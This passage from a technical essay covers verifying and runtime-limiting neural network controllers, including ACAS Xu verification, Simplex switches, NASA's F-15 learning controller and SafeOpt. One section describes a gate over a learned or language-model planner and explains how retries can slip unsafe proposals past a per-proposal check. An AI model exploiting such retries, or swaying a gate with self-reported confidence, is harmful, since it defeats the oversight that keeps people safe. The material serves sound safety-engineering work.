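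Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had gone wrong, the failure rate would be below about two per million encounters at 95% confidence, but only for the mix of encounters simulated. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of the collision-avoidance networks for every input in a region.

Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, using an extension of the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear constraints. Each neuron has one variable for its input and another for its output. The two can be inconsistent at first, and the search repairs these inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing that neuron five times. It also keeps tightening the range of each variable, which can show that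 a neuron is always on or always off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons settled all the others. The property holds if the search exhausts every case without finding a violating input, and any such input it does find gives engineers a concrete failure to study.

The best general-purpose solver answered three of eight simple questions under a four-hour limit. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues then used Reluplex to check ten properties of practical interest. Two of them require that a network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested. Another requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of 45 networks in about 110 hours of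 computing and ran out of time on the other four.

The eighth property failed. Reluplex found an input on which a network disagreed with the table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulation, and the team planned to retrain the network. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which the check gave a result. The team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so the fault was in the property.

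The ACAS Xu problems are now easy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, where organisers run rival tools on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. One of these tools, Vibecheck, came second overall. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

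Engineers can also repair a network that fails. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes networks that correct their own output when it would violate a written property. The method guaranteed the relevant properties for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, including 36 that had violated at least one. It does not prevent bad advisories that the written properties don't cover.

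### From single advisories to whole encounters

Each of the ten properties concerns one advisory at a time, so none of them guarantees that the two aircraft will miss each other. In flight, each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. A closed-loop proof covers this cycle. It starts with a box of encounter states and bounds which advisories the network could give anywhere in the box. It then calculates where the aircraft could be a moment later under each of those advisories, which gives new boxes, and repeats. If no box touches the collision zone, no encounter that starts in the first box can end in a collision.

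Julian and Kochenderfer proved closed-loop avoidance properties in 2019, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Their proofs covered HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises changes of climb rate. Both are simplified open-source systems inspired by early ACAS prototypes. A 2023 comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance found none that was both complete and scalable.

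The 2026 competition also included closed-loop problems. In one group, a tool must show, for every state in a bounded range, that a safe set of states meets the safety constraints and that the system can never leave it. The best tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six, on networks with at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs. Another group concerned the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor drone. Two tools settled all 80 problems, and the property held in 68. These problems modeled the drone's motion with a second trained network, so the proofs apply to that approximation and may not hold for a real drone. A closed-loop proof for collision avoidance likewise depends on assumptions about how the intruder flies and how promptly the pilot obeys.

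### Safety Nets

Unlike most learned systems, ACAS Xu has a complete specification. The table gives the right advisory for every state it lists, so engineers can require the network to agree with it every time. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), which proposes a different way to shrink the table, reports that networks alone matched it in only about 57% to 70% of the states that need an avoidance manoeuvre. Average accuracy hides this weakness because the networks do better in the states where no manoeuvre is needed.

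A Safety Net keeps the network and adds a store of every input for which the network's output differs from the table's. In operation, a checking module searches the store first and runs the network only if the input isn't there. A better network needs a smaller store, but the combined system matches the table even if the network is poor.

Damour and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021. According to Christensen and colleagues, Damour's team divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes with boundaries at the table's values. For each box, they used a fast bounding tool to try to prove that every advisory the network could give there was consistent with the table. They then ran Reluplex and another solver on the undecided boxes, and put the table entries for any box still unconfirmed into the store. The result covers every input inside the boxes, including those between table entries, but only for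 one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time remaining.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), replaced these proofs in August 2026 with a check of every grid point in the HCAS and VCAS tables. HCAS has 40 networks with 53,792 points each, and VCAS has nine with about 4.05 million each. The researchers trained and tested the networks on all of these points. Testing on the training data is usually a serious mistake, but it isn't here because the grid contains every input the networks will ever receive.

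The HCAS networks gave the right advisory on 99.65% of grid points and the VCAS networks on 97.77%. With the stored exceptions, HCAS takes 4.76 MiB and VCAS takes 222.83 MiB, almost all of it for the exceptions. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X, the wider family of systems, would need as a table. This comparison greatly overstates the reduction in size, because the simplified grids cover only a small part of the full system. A plain list with one byte for the advisory at each grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the corresponding Safety Net in each case.

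A more compact format for the exceptions would cut the VCAS total to an estimated 20 MiB. The full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each part of the system. Compression might save memory there, though Christensen and colleagues expect the Safety Net to be considerably larger too. Their experiment shows that a network with a store of exceptions can reproduce a table exactly, but it does not settle whether using the network saves any memory.

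The guarantee also holds only at the grid points, so the system rounds each real encounter to the nearest one. HCAS bearings are 9 degrees apart, and its distances are 1,000 feet apart between 3,000 and 5,000 feet, so for an intruder at 4,400 feet the system gives the advisory for 4,000. Because of this rounding, the network receives only inputs that someone has checked. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had proposed the same step so that engineers could verify ACAS Xu networks by listing their inputs. But the original tables interpolate scores between neighbouring points, and the interpolated advisory may differ from the rounded one. The 2021 boxes covered those in-between states, and Christensen and colleagues leave a similar extension of their own method to future work.

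They argue that the exhaustive check would also meet several of EASA's objectives for machine learning. The check is possible only because the systems have so few inputs. There are $2^{1024}$ possible black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels, far too many to check.

### Properties of pictures and sentences

The runway network has no table or other written specification to check it against, so verifiers of such networks usually prove robustness instead, meaning that slight changes to a given picture don't change the answer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that most work in the field had been on this kind of property.

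A proof can cover more than slight changes to a picture if the pictures are described by what is in the scene. For a set of competition problems about a taxiing aircraft, researchers joined the steering network to an image generator, which turns the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two other numbers into a camera picture. The joined network has four inputs, so a proof can cover a range of positions on the taxiway. Each problem is to determine whether the steering output stays within a margin of a simple formula. Several tools settled all 60 problems, and the property held in 59. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can draw. The other two inputs have to represent all variation in the surroundings, and if the generator never draws snow, the proofs don't apply to a snowy taxiway.

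In another set, built from a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor rooms, the task is to prove that a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves. The best tools proved this in 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree.

Researchers have tried something similar for text. They took sentences, such as a user's question about whether a chatbot is a robot, generated rewordings, and converted each into a point described by 30 numbers. They then checked whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all the rewordings of a sentence. This property held for 418 of 1,080 boxes. A box contains points that match no sentence, so a violation may never occur in a real conversation. The proof also depends on which rewordings the researchers thought to include.

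### How large a network the tools can handle

Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They built networks that encode logic puzzles, so that finding an input that violates the property also solves the puzzle. A method that was fast on every network would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, and no one has found one. Verification tools rely on the networks that engineers build being easier to check than the worst case.

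The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 properties cover input changes ranging from a change in a single pixel to small changes in all 150,528 input values. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 within the total time limit of six hours. VGG16 is about one-fiftieth the size of the 7-billion-weight language model for which Lotfi and colleagues obtained a non-vacuous statistical bound.

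The type of network matters as much as its size. One set uses two vision transformers, which process images with the same kind of architecture as language models, and each has fewer than 80,000 parameters. The winner proved only 123 of the 200 robustness properties, even though each property allows a pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but Ladner and colleagues counted ten incorrect or unsupported answers from ACT on other problems. The designers of this set had also filtered out most cases with counterexamples, and those cases could have exposed a false proof.

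Engineers can also train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. The competition used six image classifiers of this kind. One of them, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR10, classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66.0%, a tool could also prove that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 would not change the answer. When the researchers trained the same design to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the two figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Even for these networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks exceeded a limit of 1,000 seconds.

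The tools can be wrong. Most reason about exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds at every step, so an input very close to a boundary may get different answers on different hardware. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex for speed and acknowledged that they could not guarantee its results. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers. The winner gave one such answer, on a set that deliberately includes hard-to-find counterexamples. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check the result.

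## The case for limiting the system at run time, whatever it has learned

Verifying a large network is difficult, so many control engineers add a simpler mechanism that can overrule any command that could lead to danger. This approach, which they call runtime assurance, requires no claim about the network itself. The resulting bound depends on the mechanism working correctly, which engineers can check by ordinary means.

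### The Simplex architecture

Seto, Krogh and colleagues introduced the standard arrangement, called Simplex, in 1998 as a way to upgrade control systems safely while they run. A learned controller proposes commands. A second controller, the fallback, performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to analyse fully. They use this analysis to compute the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. At each check, a switching rule computes every state the system could reach by the next check, whatever the learned controller commands. If all of these states are in the recoverable set, the learned controller continues. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

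A system that starts in the recoverable set therefore never leaves it, and the fallback can always take over in time. This argument doesn't depend on the learned controller's weights, size or training, so it applies equally to a controller with a thousand weights or a billion.

Consider a vehicle moving in a straight line towards a wall. Let $d$ be the gap to the wall and $v$ the speed, and let the fallback brake with a constant deceleration $b$. The vehicle needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, so the recoverable set is every state with

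$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 20 metres per second, with $b$ equal to 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 40 metres. Switching at 40 metres would be too late, however, because the vehicle keeps moving between checks. If the checks are $\tau$ seconds apart and the learned controller can accelerate at up to $a$, it may continue only if

$$d - \left(v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2\right) \ge \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

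With checks every 0.1 seconds and $a = 2$, the vehicle could travel 2.01 metres before the next check and reach 20.2 metres per second, at which speed it needs 40.8 metres to stop. The fallback must therefore take over at any check where the gap is below 42.8 metres. If it took over only below 40 metres, a vehicle at 40.1 metres could pass the check, speed up, and hit the wall at about 5 metres per second despite braking fully from the next check.

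### Safety filters

A Simplex switch discards the learned command completely. A safety filter instead changes it as little as safety allows. One common design uses a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. For the vehicle, $h = d - v^2/2b$. The filter requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h,$$

so $h$ has to fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and it never becomes negative. If $u$ is the commanded acceleration, the gap shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $u$, and the requirement becomes

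$$u \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The filter passes on the permitted command closest to the learned controller's output. For example, a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second and the learned controller outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the filter leaves this command unchanged at gaps above 68 metres. At 60 metres it allows no acceleration, at 50 it brakes at 2.5 m/s², and at 40 it brakes at the maximum of 5 m/s². With $\gamma = 4$ per second, it would leave the same command unchanged until the gap fell to 47 metres and then brake more sharply. These figures assume that the filter acts continuously, so a real one needs an extra margin for the time between checks.

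### A network that learned in flight

In the 2000s, NASA flew an early version of runtime assurance around a neural network that kept learning in flight. The Intelligent Flight Control System ran on a heavily modified F-15 fighter and was meant to help a pilot control an aircraft after damage or a failure. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) describes an early design that combined a fixed-weight network with one that learned online. Its guidance mostly covers the fixed network, because NASA was still looking for ways to verify the one that learned.

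The second-generation design, which Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) describe in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, learned only in flight. A reference model turned the pilot's stick movements into the response of an ideal aircraft. The control law used a simplified model of the real aircraft to work out how to move the control surfaces, and ordinary feedback corrected the error that remained. If the aircraft had changed, the error persisted, and the network learned to add a correction $U_{ad}$. In a simplified form, the correction was a weighted sum of the network's inputs $B_a$:

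$$U_{ad} = W^{T}B_a, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = -G\left(U_{err}B_a + L\,|U_{err}|\,W\right).$$

Here $W$ is the list of weights, $U_{err}$ is the feedback system's error signal, and $G$ sets the learning speed. The term with $L$ pulls the weights towards zero to stop them growing without limit. Bosworth explains in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that changing these weights had the same effect as changing the feedback system's gains, which set how strongly it reacts to an error. The pitch network had seven weights, one of which added a new response to the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

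Good control can disrupt this kind of learning, because once the error is small, most of what remains is sensor noise, and a network that keeps learning starts to fit the noise. The engineers added dead zones so that the network ignored small errors. To size them, they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator without failures and set each dead zone at 120% of the errors they observed. They also capped the size of each weight.

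### Limits on the network's authority

The network ran on a single computer, while the main flight controls ran on four redundant channels. According to *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009), the engineers assumed that the single computer could send an extreme command at any moment. They put the protection in the redundant flight computers, which ran their safety monitors 80 times a second.

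One monitor, the floating limiter, kept a moving window around the network's command. Inside the window, the command could change at the maximum rate. When it reached the edge, the limiter allowed only a slow drift and started a counter. If the command stayed at the edge too long, or reached a fixed outer limit, the flight computers disconnected the network and faded back to conventional control over one second. The jolt from even a worst-case error in the network's command had to stay within 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways.

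A second monitor estimated the loads at 40 places on the airframe and disconnected the network if any load exceeded its design limit. The project also required every manoeuvre to stay below 80% of the structural load limit. Larson and colleagues list further conditions for using the network, including an angle of attack between −4 and 12 degrees, an altitude between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, and a speed between Mach 0.55 and 0.95. If the aircraft left any of these ranges, it returned to conventional control. The pilot could choose among three networks from a cockpit display, and each had the same kind of protection.

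This closely resembles Simplex, with the conventional control law as the fallback. The main difference is that Burken and Larson base their case on tests of the limits rather than on a calculated recoverable set.

### The attempt to prove stability

The team also tried to prove that the learning controller was stable. The usual method is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that is positive everywhere except at the desired state and never increases as the system moves. Larson and colleagues cite such a proof, which guarantees that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. But Burken and Larson report that the project's attempt to use Lyapunov methods for verification "was not conclusive".

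Both statements can be true, because a theorem about a controller depends on assumptions that may not hold for a particular aircraft. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, writes that such a proof needs a mathematical model of the aircraft in every flight condition of interest, and damage changes the aircraft. The proof also doesn't show how quickly the network learns, and a correction that arrives too late may not save the aircraft. Nor does the theory give the size of the final error bound (Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*), so the bound gives a pilot little reassurance. Burken and Larson write that the project eventually verified the system by limiting the size of the signals that the network's computer could send.

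### A confidence estimate for the network

NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Confidence Tool to estimate, while the aircraft was flying, how reliable the network's output was. The tool treats the weights as uncertain and uses Bayesian statistics to calculate how much the output could vary as a result. For an output of the form $W^T B_a$, if the matrix $S$ describes the uncertainty in the weights, the variance is

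$$B_a^{T} S B_a,$$

plus an allowance for noise. A small variance gives a narrow error bar. This confidence concerns only the network's output and does not limit how often the aircraft will get into trouble.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues demonstrated the tool in the F-15 simulator. The error bar was narrow in normal flight, widened sharply after a canard (a small control surface ahead of the wing) failed, and narrowed again as the network learned to compensate. Jacklin and colleagues suggest using this signal to start and stop learning. They acknowledge that the tool cannot tell whether the network has found the best solution or settled on a worse one nearby. A narrow error bar therefore shows that the network has settled, possibly on a poor correction. They add that a modified version could guarantee a limit on the network's error for certification. A variance alone could not provide that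 guarantee, because there is always some probability that the error falls outside the error bar.

### What the flights showed

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that in 2006 the network learned in real time during flights in which the flight control system imitated failures. In one group of tests, engineers multiplied the canards' normal response to the angle of attack by a factor, and a negative factor made the canards move the wrong way. Bosworth describes how they made the factor more negative in steps. Pilots checked that they could control the aircraft first without the network and then with it. By the time of Bosworth's report, they had reached −1.75 without the network and −1.5 with it.

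Without the network, the aircraft came close to instability. One measure of the distance from instability is the gain margin, which here is how much the control system's response could weaken before the aircraft became unstable. The response could lose about 46% of its strength at a factor of −0.5, and only about 7% at −1.75. With the network on, the margins improved and the aircraft followed the reference model more closely. But the weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred, so any measurement of the adapted aircraft described only the weights it had at that moment.

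The network did less well with a jammed control surface. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, tested it with a frozen stabilator, one of the moving surfaces at the tail. Learning helped little or not at all with failures of this type, and the system was prone to pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response amplify each other. NASA later designed an improved controller that performed significantly better in flight.

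The floating limiter disconnected the network 14 times. Burken and Larson do not say how many of the commands that triggered these disconnections would have been dangerous, so the number is evidence that the limiter worked but not that it prevented any accidents. The flights show that engineers could let pilots try a learning network without first proving that it learned correctly.

### The certification gaps

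Jacklin wrote in 2008 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not certified any flight controller that learned during operation for use in national airspace. The FAA had accepted gain scheduling, in which engineers choose settings in advance for each flight condition and the computer selects among them. Jacklin reviewed 25 topics in DO-178B, the software standard the FAA used, and judged six harder to satisfy for a learning controller, including stating the requirements, planning the verification and writing the test cases.

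A basic difficulty is that several sets of weights may correct a failure equally well, and some failures may have no set that works. The usual stability margins also lose their meaning while the gains keep changing. Simulation can help, but the number of cases grows quickly. Testing every combination of ten quantities at five values each takes almost ten million runs.

Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) reached a similar conclusion in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study by Honeywell and NASA that the FAA published without adopting it as policy. A learning system has infinitely many possible settings, and testers may not know what output to expect because it depends on what the system has learned so far. They recommend keeping every learned setting within a range that engineers can verify, with monitors that detect a breach and a defined way to recover. They also identify two missing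 techniques, one for sorting the learned states into a manageable number of groups and one for measuring how many of those states the tests have covered.

The F-15's limiters avoid part of this problem, because engineers can test a limiter against any command without knowing how the network produced it. Testing the limiters cannot show that the network will help a pilot in trouble, and the gaps Jacklin describes still apply to that claim.

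### Replacing the network without a new safety argument

Manufacturers retrain networks often, so a safety argument that still holds when the network changes would be valuable. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (September 2026), Wan, Xie and colleagues proved that this is possible under certain conditions. In their setup, a generator, such as a learned controller or a language-model planner, proposes actions. A gate admits or rejects each proposal, and a fallback takes over after a rejection.

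They first show how a common kind of gate can fail. Suppose the gate tests each proposal separately and wrongly admits 5% of the unsafe ones. If the generator keeps trying until something gets through, and the errors are independent, the chance that the gate admits at least one of ten unsafe proposals is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

With 50 proposals it is 0.92. This can happen without a malicious generator, since many planners routinely retry after a rejection.

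The gate can solve this problem by certifying a whole set of actions before the generator chooses one. Wan and colleagues prove that the worst generator's chance of carrying out an uncertifiable action then equals the chance that the set contains one. This is because a generator can carry out such an action only if it is in the set, and if it is, a generator with complete information can pick it. Retries no longer matter because the calculation already covers the worst possible choice.

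Over a whole period of operation, the chance of breaking the safety rule is at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

$\Gamma$ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the gate's range of possible states. $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that, at step $t$, the gate admits an action that is unsafe for at least one state in that range. $\eta$ is the chance that the engineers' analysis of the vehicle and its fallback fails. The generator does not appear in the formula, so a poor generator makes the fallback take over more often but does not change the bound.

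The middle term can easily make the bound too loose to be useful. A gate that runs 80 times a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of error each time, adds 0.29 to the bound over an hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic check, for which $\varepsilon_t$ is zero, leaving all the statistical risk in the state estimate. In the braking example, suppose the sensors may overstate the gap by up to 3 metres and understate the speed by up to 0.5 metres per second. A deterministic gate would allow for the worst case of both errors and switch at a measured gap of 47.9 metres instead of 42.8.

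The result holds only if every command from the generator passes through the gate, and the gate doesn't relax its check because of anything the generator reports, such as high confidence in its own proposal. The limits on $\Gamma$ and $\eta$ must also hold whatever the generator does. Error rates measured only with the old generator are therefore not enough, because a new one may take the vehicle into conditions where the sensors do worse. Changing the state estimate, the admission check or the fallback requires a new argument. The theorem covers a single gate and assumes the set of safe actions is known, although that set may be the hardest part to calculate for a complicated vehicle.

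### What the limit costs

A runtime limit has to allow for everything the engineers don't know. If the braking vehicle cannot tell whether the road is wet, and a wet road halves its braking, the smallest safe gap to the wall at 20 metres per second rises from 42.8 metres to 83.6. On a dry road, the fallback would then take over almost twice as far from the wall as necessary. Some engineers therefore start with a narrow limit and widen it as they collect data.

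Wan and colleagues also prove that no gate can avoid this cost by being cleverer. Suppose an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let $\beta$ be the chance that the gate refuses it when it is safe, $\alpha$ the chance that the gate certifies an unsafe action in the other state, and $\delta$ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the sensors can tell the two states apart. Then

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

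If the sensors cannot distinguish a wet road from a dry one at all, $\delta$ is 0. A gate that keeps $\alpha$ at 1% must then refuse the action on a dry road at least 99% of the time. Engineers can still keep the vehicle off wet roads, permit only actions that are safe on both, or hand control to the fallback.

Sensor quality therefore limits what any gate can do. On the F-15, the monitors had redundant sources for all their inputs except the network's own command and the sideslip angle (how far the nose points away from the direction of travel). Engineers were unsure about the sideslip signal, so they gave the network several alternative sources for it. The runway network poses a harder problem because it is a sensor. A gate that relies on the network to locate the runway inherits its errors, so limiting $\Gamma$ again requires bounding the network's error rate. Runtime assurance avoids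 this only if the gate has an independent source of position, such as satellite navigation. Statistical alarms can warn that conditions have drifted, but they can't provide that position.

Some tasks have no safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. On a landing approach, it can climb away and try again, but it may not be able to if it is short of fuel. The F-15 could return to conventional control because its failures were simulated and the airframe was sound. With real damage, conventional control might not keep an aircraft flying, and the damage might also push the angle of attack past 12 degrees, where the network disconnects. The pilot would then lose the network's help when they most needed it. Relaxing the limit would keep the network connected, but the aircraft's safety would depend on what the network had learned.

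## The case for learning inside a limit that data widen

Engineers who know little about a system can start it in a small region where they know it is safe, measure how it behaves there, and enlarge the region when the measurements justify it. They accept a tight limit because they expect it to be temporary. The process resembles the staged licences that Tate and colleagues proposed for drones, but here a computer recalculates the limit after each trial or every few seconds of flight.

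A typical use is tuning a robot's controller, which has a few adjustable settings, such as how strongly it reacts to an error. Engineers look for the best values by running trials on the real robot. Each trial has a safety margin that must stay above zero, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. To decide whether to try new values, engineers need a prediction of the margin and a limit on how wrong that prediction could be.

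### Predictions with a stated uncertainty

A Gaussian process gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every untried setting. It treats the margins at different settings as correlated, and a formula called the kernel determines how strongly. In one common kernel, the margins at two settings a distance $r$ apart have correlation $e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how far one can move before the margin is likely to change much.

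Take two settings with the same predicted margin $m$, the same standard deviation $s$ and correlation $\rho$. If engineers measure one of them exactly and find a margin of $y$, the prediction and standard deviation for the other become

$$m + \rho(y - m) \quad\text{and}\quad s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

With many noisy measurements the calculation uses matrices, but it works in the same way.

Suppose engineers permit a setting only if its lower limit, the prediction minus three standard deviations, is above zero. A setting with a predicted margin of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.4 has a lower limit of −0.3, so they reject it. They then measure a neighbouring setting in the starting region, where they know the margin is positive but not how large it is. If the correlation between the two margins is 0.87 and the measured margin is 0.9, the prediction for the rejected setting stays at 0.9 and its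 standard deviation falls to 0.2. Its lower limit rises to 0.3, so they now permit it.

If the neighbour's margin had been only 0.5, the prediction would have fallen to 0.55 and the lower limit would have been −0.05, which would still have meant a refusal. The standard deviation would have been 0.2 in both cases, because it depends on the kernel and on where engineers measure, not on the values they measure. If the kernel assumes the function is smoother than it is, the standard deviation will be too small, and a surprising measurement will not increase it unless engineers also refit the kernel.

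### The SafeOpt algorithm

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that engineers already know to be safe, then repeats four steps.

1. For each setting $x$, it calculates a confidence interval from the prediction $\mu(x)$, the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ and a multiplier $b$:

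$$\mu(x) \pm b\,\sigma(x).$$

It keeps only the part that overlaps with earlier intervals for the same setting, so an interval can shrink but never grow.

2. It updates the safe set. The original rule uses a limit $L$ on how fast the margin can change. If a safe setting has a lower limit of 0.3 and the margin can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, every setting within 0.15 units is also safe. Sui and colleagues note that one can instead admit a setting on its own lower limit, as in the example above.

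3. It chooses the next trial from two groups of safe settings. One contains every setting that might be the best, because its upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit. The other contains every setting that could enlarge the safe set if its result were as good as its upper limit. SafeOpt picks the setting with the widest interval from the two groups combined.

4. It runs the trial and adds the result to the Gaussian process. The narrower intervals may admit new settings, and the cycle repeats.

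A simpler method always tries the safe setting with the highest upper limit. Sui and colleagues found that this sometimes got stuck, because it ignored mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set that would have led to better ones. If unsafe settings surround the starting region, SafeOpt will never reach a better region beyond them either.

SafeOpt was tested on artificial functions, film ratings and recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries. In the rat data, each setting was a pattern of electrodes stimulating the spinal cord, and a weak response counted as unsafe. An ordinary search method soon chose unsafe patterns, while SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set safely. However, the kernel came from 351 recorded stimulations, and a therapist starting with a new patient might have no such records.

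### Where the multiplier comes from

In this setting the true function is fixed and the chance lies in the measurement noise. The multiplier has to be large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the function stays inside the intervals at every setting and after every trial. Sui and colleagues use

$$b = \sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)}.$$

Here $t$ is the trial number, $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ trials could reveal about the function, and $B$ is a limit on the function's complexity. If $B$ is correct, all of SafeOpt's trials are safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that this guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the function, provided its complexity stays within the limit.

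This multiplier is too large for practical use. At the twentieth trial, with $\delta = 0.01$, $B = 10$ and $\gamma_t$ as low as 1, it is about 363. To admit the setting with a predicted margin of 0.9, engineers would have to reduce the prediction's standard deviation below 0.0025.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a tighter formula that follows from earlier theory:

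$$b = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + \frac{K}{\lambda}\right) + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

$R$ limits the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance the Gaussian process assumes, and $K$ contains the kernel's values for every pair of measured settings. The multiplier is still at least $B$. With $B = 10$, the setting in the example remains excluded until its standard deviation is below 0.09.

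### Learning to fly without crashing

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a small four-rotor drone. They accepted each setting based only on its lower limit and, according to Fiedler and colleagues, fixed the multiplier at 2.

SafeOpt evaluates a whole trial at a time. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) instead calculates a limit that applies at every moment of a drone's flight. It uses a rough model of the drone's vertical motion and treats everything the model leaves out as an unknown disturbance, measured as an acceleration. Reachability analysis then finds the states from which some sequence of commands can keep the drone off the floor and ceiling, even if the disturbance always takes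 the worst value in its assumed range. As in Simplex, a learning controller flies the drone inside this safe set, and a fallback takes over at the edge.

Data widen the safe set by narrowing the range of the disturbance. Suppose, with invented figures, that full thrust can slow a drone's descent by 5 m/s² without any disturbance. If the disturbance could be as much as 1.5 m/s², engineers can count on only 3.5 m/s², and a drone descending at 2 m/s needs 0.57 m to stop. If measurements lower the maximum disturbance to 0.5 m/s², the drone needs 0.44 m and may fly lower at the same speed. Fisac and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the difference between the model's predictions and the measured motion, and used its 95% interval at each state as the new range. The 95% is a degree of belief about each state separately, so the belief that the range is right at every state is weaker.

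In the first experiment, the learning controller started with all its weights at zero and the disturbance range fixed at ±1.5 m/s². The drone began in mid-air and immediately fell, but the fallback applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The drone hovered there for a while, because the fallback kept interrupting and the learner got little useful experience. After about 40 seconds it began to climb towards its target. By 60 seconds it was roughly following a path between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres, and it never crashed.

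The second experiment allowed the safe set to change. After 10 seconds of flight, the system took about 2 seconds to compute a new disturbance range from the data, then switched to a larger safe set. This set was too large. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the predicted range, and the fallback repeatedly kept it away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the system computed a third set, larger than the first but smaller than the second, and the drone resumed its task without further interventions of this kind.

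A separate check on the limit protected the drone. As measurements arrive, the system recalculates the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the assumed range, and the fallback takes over if that probability falls too low. A third experiment tested this check by turning on a fan that pushed air at a lighter drone, an effect missing from the model. The drone hit the ground several times without the check, but stayed out of the disturbed air near the floor with it.

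These flights show the mechanism working with only two state variables, height and vertical speed, and the calculation becomes much harder as variables are added. The check also applies only to the current state, so it cannot guarantee that the drone will remain safe. Fisac and colleagues derived a stronger check that covers whole boundaries of the safe set, but numerical methods could evaluate it efficiently at only about 25 points.

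### The unknown complexity of the function

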